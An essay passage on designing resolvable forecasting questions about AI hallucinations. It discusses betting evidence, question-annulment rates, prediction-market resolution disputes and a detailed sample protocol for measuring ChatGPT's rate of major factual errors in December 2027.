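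A judge can settle a bet by applying its criteria, but this settles the underlying disagreement only if the two sides expected different results. Suppose GPT-4o had a 90 percent chance of passing under Alexander's theory and a 10 percent chance under Vitor's. After it passed, an observer who had considered the two theories equally likely should put the probability of Alexander's at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90 percent. If the chance of passing was 60 percent under Marcus's theory, because models can memorise public prompts, the same comparison between Alexander and Marcus would put the probability of Alexander's theory at only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. The five pictures would be strong evidence against Vitor's theory but weak evidence against that of Marcus, who had made no bet.

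Alexander also won a $250,000 bet on the origin of COVID-19, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*. He won because a poll of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, continued to favour a natural origin over a laboratory leak. The bettors chose a poll because they could observe its result without waiting for proof of the origin, but it measures only informed opinion about where the virus came from.

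Anyone who writes a forecasting question about hallucinations has to decide which dispute it should settle. In the Astral Codex Ten comments, Marcus wrote that his main claim in 2022 had been that scaling up training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. A chatbot with web search that almost never misled its users would be a great success as a product, but it wouldn't refute that claim.

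### How often careful wording fails

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, estimate how often forecasting questions are unusable even after screening. They built a system in which language models write questions and other models check them for ambiguity. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of these and rejected 12, or 8 percent, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

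An expert later resolved 100 of the questions by hand and had to annul three because the data were missing. A US government shutdown had stopped one set of figures, and the sources named in the other two questions didn't publish the numbers they needed. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that the annulment rate is 3.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 1.1 to 8.4. They put Metaculus's historical rate at about 8 percent.

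Annulments probably undercount ambiguous questions, since a resolver can also rule on an unclear one. Three copies of the automated resolver disagreed on 8.7 percent of the questions, though some disagreements came from poor research rather than unclear wording. Most of the questions were about events such as court rulings and new regulations. Questions about hallucinations are likely to be harder to resolve, because someone has to judge hundreds of answers first.

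Forecasters who grade themselves have the same trouble. Planned Obsolescence made ten forecasts about AI in January 2026 and scored them in August, and at least three had no clear verdict. One was that AI could organise a child's birthday party, which may have happened without anyone documenting it. Another was that AI would not write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August, AI agents had produced good enough mathematics, but several people doubted that the agents could explain it well enough to write the paper. Planned Obsolescence called this forecast ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because its author had been thinking mostly about the mathematics when making it.

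Real-money prediction markets often have to choose between the letter and the spirit of a rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* collects examples. Kalshi ran a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars and promised to settle it when a major news source published the figure. The *New York Times* published a number within minutes without labelling it preliminary, then published a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid out on the first number. Polymarket relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War to decide whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian town. Hours before the deadline, someone at the institute changed the map to show a capture that had not happened, and Polymarket settled the market as Yes.

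The argument for following the letter of the rules is that forecasters can read them. If a resolver may depart from the rules whenever the result looks wrong, people have to forecast the resolver's opinion, as they did when a Manifold creator kept changing what "fixed" meant. The argument against is that nobody can foresee everything, so a literal ruling may record something false. People who bet on the size of the Oscars audience wanted to predict how many people watched, but the winners were those closest to a number that the newspaper itself had replaced.

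When a question's wording is clear, it should probably take priority over the question's purpose, because people have already committed themselves based on that wording. But the wording can be unclear. Polymarket defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive "intended to establish control" over part of the country. When US forces bombed Venezuela and seized its president in January 2026, resolving the question required deciding what the United States intended. Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion. For such cases, the question's writer should state its purpose in advance so that the resolver doesn't have to guess it.

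### A question for December 2027

In the sample question about hallucinations below, Group A and Group B stand for two university research groups that take no money from AI companies.

*How often will ChatGPT give seriously wrong answers to ordinary questions in December 2027?*

1. The purpose is to estimate how often ChatGPT seriously misinforms people who ask it everyday factual questions.
2. From 1 to 7 December 2027, Group A puts 1,500 questions to ChatGPT through new free accounts in the United States, with every setting at its default. Each question goes into a new chat once, and only the first reply counts.
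3. Group A draws the questions at random in January 2027 from factual questions in English that volunteers sent to any chatbot in the previous three months. It keeps them unchanged and secret until it publishes the result. When forecasting opens on 1 February 2027, it publishes a digital fingerprint of the file and 100 other questions from the same source.
4. A major error is a false statement, presented as fact, that would change what a reasonable person concludes or does about the matter in question. Graders go by the facts on the day of the reply.
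5. The error rate is the number of answers with at least one major error, divided by the number of questions answered. A reply that only declines or admits ignorance is not an answer, but one that corrects a false premise is. If ChatGPT answers fewer than 1,350 questions, it misses every threshold.
6. Two people grade each answer independently as "major error", "no major error" or "cannot tell". If exactly one of them chooses "major error", a third person grades it too. An answer counts as wrong only if two graders choose "major error".
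7. Forecasters consider thresholds of 20, 5 and 1 percent separately. For a threshold *t* and *n* answers, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*). ChatGPT meets a threshold if its error rate is below it by at least the margin, and misses it if the rate is above it by at least the margin. Any other result is "too close to call", and forecasters give that outcome a probability as well.
8. Group B holds a copy of the questions and any saved replies. If Group A has not published a result by 31 March 2028, Group B runs or finishes the test by 30 June. If neither group publishes by then, or if OpenAI no longer offers a free general assistant under any name, the question is void.
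9. Where these rules are clear, the group follows them even if the result looks odd. Where they are unclear, it chooses the reading that best fits the purpose and publishes its reasons.

Naming the product and its settings prevents an argument about whether to test the bare model, the free product or the best paid model. Using new accounts that look like ordinary customers' makes it difficult for OpenAI to treat the testers differently. Counting only the first reply stops a resolver from retrying until they get the answer they want. These restrictions also mean that the result won't apply to paying users, other languages or long conversations.

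Freezing the sample prevents surprises like the one Vectara's new documents would have caused, and keeping the questions secret prevents the suspicion that Marcus raised about Alexander's prompts. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file. Changing even one letter of the file would change the code, so anyone can check afterwards that Group A didn't swap the questions. But forecasters have to predict the result of a test they can't see. They can try the 100 published questions on the current ChatGPT, but if eight answers contained major errors, the 95 percent interval for the error rate would run from about 4 to 15 percent.

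The questions also stay secret for only one test, because asking ChatGPT the questions reveals them to OpenAI. People who share their chats with researchers will probably hold back the most private ones, including many about their health, so the sample will underrepresent those. By December 2027, the questions about current events will be a year old and may be easier for ChatGPT than questions about the latest news.

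The definition of a major error prevents disputes over trivial mistakes. If someone asks which bus goes to the airport, a wrong bus number is a major error, but a wrong year for when the route opened is not. Graders must still judge what would change a reasonable person's decision, and careful graders will sometimes disagree. The definition also excludes true statements that the cited source doesn't support, which may matter a good deal to a student or a lawyer.

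The minimum of 1,350 answers, 90 percent of the sample, stops a chatbot from passing by declining too many questions, but still allows sensible caution. Suppose ChatGPT would otherwise make major errors in 200 of its 1,500 answers. If it identified and declined 150 of those, it would make 50 errors in 1,350 answers, a rate of 3.7 percent instead of 13.3, and would just meet the 5 percent threshold. However, the minimum could penalise an honest chatbot if more than a tenth of the questions turned out to be unanswerable.

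Using human graders avoids the objection that one language model is marking another, and requiring two votes makes it possible to test a low threshold. Suppose each grader catches 80 percent of the wrong answers and flags 3 percent of the correct ones. With one grader, a chatbot with a real error rate of 1 percent would have a measured rate of 3.8 percent. If graders make their mistakes independently, the two-vote rule catches about 90 percent of the wrong answers and flags fewer than 0.3 percent of the correct ones, so the measured rate is about 1.2 percent. Real graders will do worse, because they may consult the same inaccurate websites.

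Under the two-vote rule, an answer also passes if one grader chooses "major error", another "no major error" and the third "cannot tell". This favours OpenAI and lets through some of the obscure falsehoods that Emily Bender worried about, but failing such answers would count claims as errors when nobody had shown them to be false. If each verdict takes 15 minutes and 15 percent of the answers need a third grader, grading takes about 806 hours and costs roughly $48,000 at $60 an hour.

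The table applies the margin rule to a test in which ChatGPT answers all 1,500 questions.

| Threshold | Meets it | Too close to call | Misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 269 wrong answers or fewer | 270 to 330 | 331 or more |
| 5% | 58 or fewer | 59 to 91 | 92 or more |
| 1% | 7 or fewer | 8 to 22 | 23 or more |

The margin rule prevents one disputed answer from turning a No into a Yes, a result the losing side could reasonably call luck. But it also means the test may be inconclusive when the result is close. A product with a true error rate of 3 percent would meet the 5 percent threshold about 98 percent of the time. A product with a rate of 4 percent would meet it only about 42 percent of the time, and would otherwise almost certainly be too close to call. The uncertain range is especially wide at the lowest threshold, where it runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 percent.

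Separate thresholds keep two people from arguing about "largely eliminated" when they expect nearly the same future. Suppose an optimist gives ChatGPT a 98 percent chance of meeting the 20 percent threshold, 80 percent for the 5 percent threshold and 25 percent for the 1 percent threshold, while a sceptic's figures are 95, 35 and 3. They have almost nothing to bet on at the 20 percent threshold, but they disagree sharply at the 5 percent threshold. If ChatGPT then gave 30 wrong answers, it would meet the first two thresholds and miss the third, and the optimist would have been right about the 5 percent threshold, where they disagreed most. But all three results come from the same test, so an unrepresentative sample could distort them all.

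The fallback to Group B deals with missing data, which was the problem in all three questions that the expert annulled for Bosse and colleagues. It also keeps the question from resolving as No because nobody measured anything. However, forecasters may have to wait until mid-2028 to learn that the question is void, and somebody has to pay a second group to stand ready.

The final rule stops the group from inventing a new standard after seeing the result, but it can produce a verdict that almost everyone finds absurd. If ChatGPT answered 1,349 questions with only two major errors, it would miss all three thresholds because it answered one question too few, and Group A would have to announce that result.
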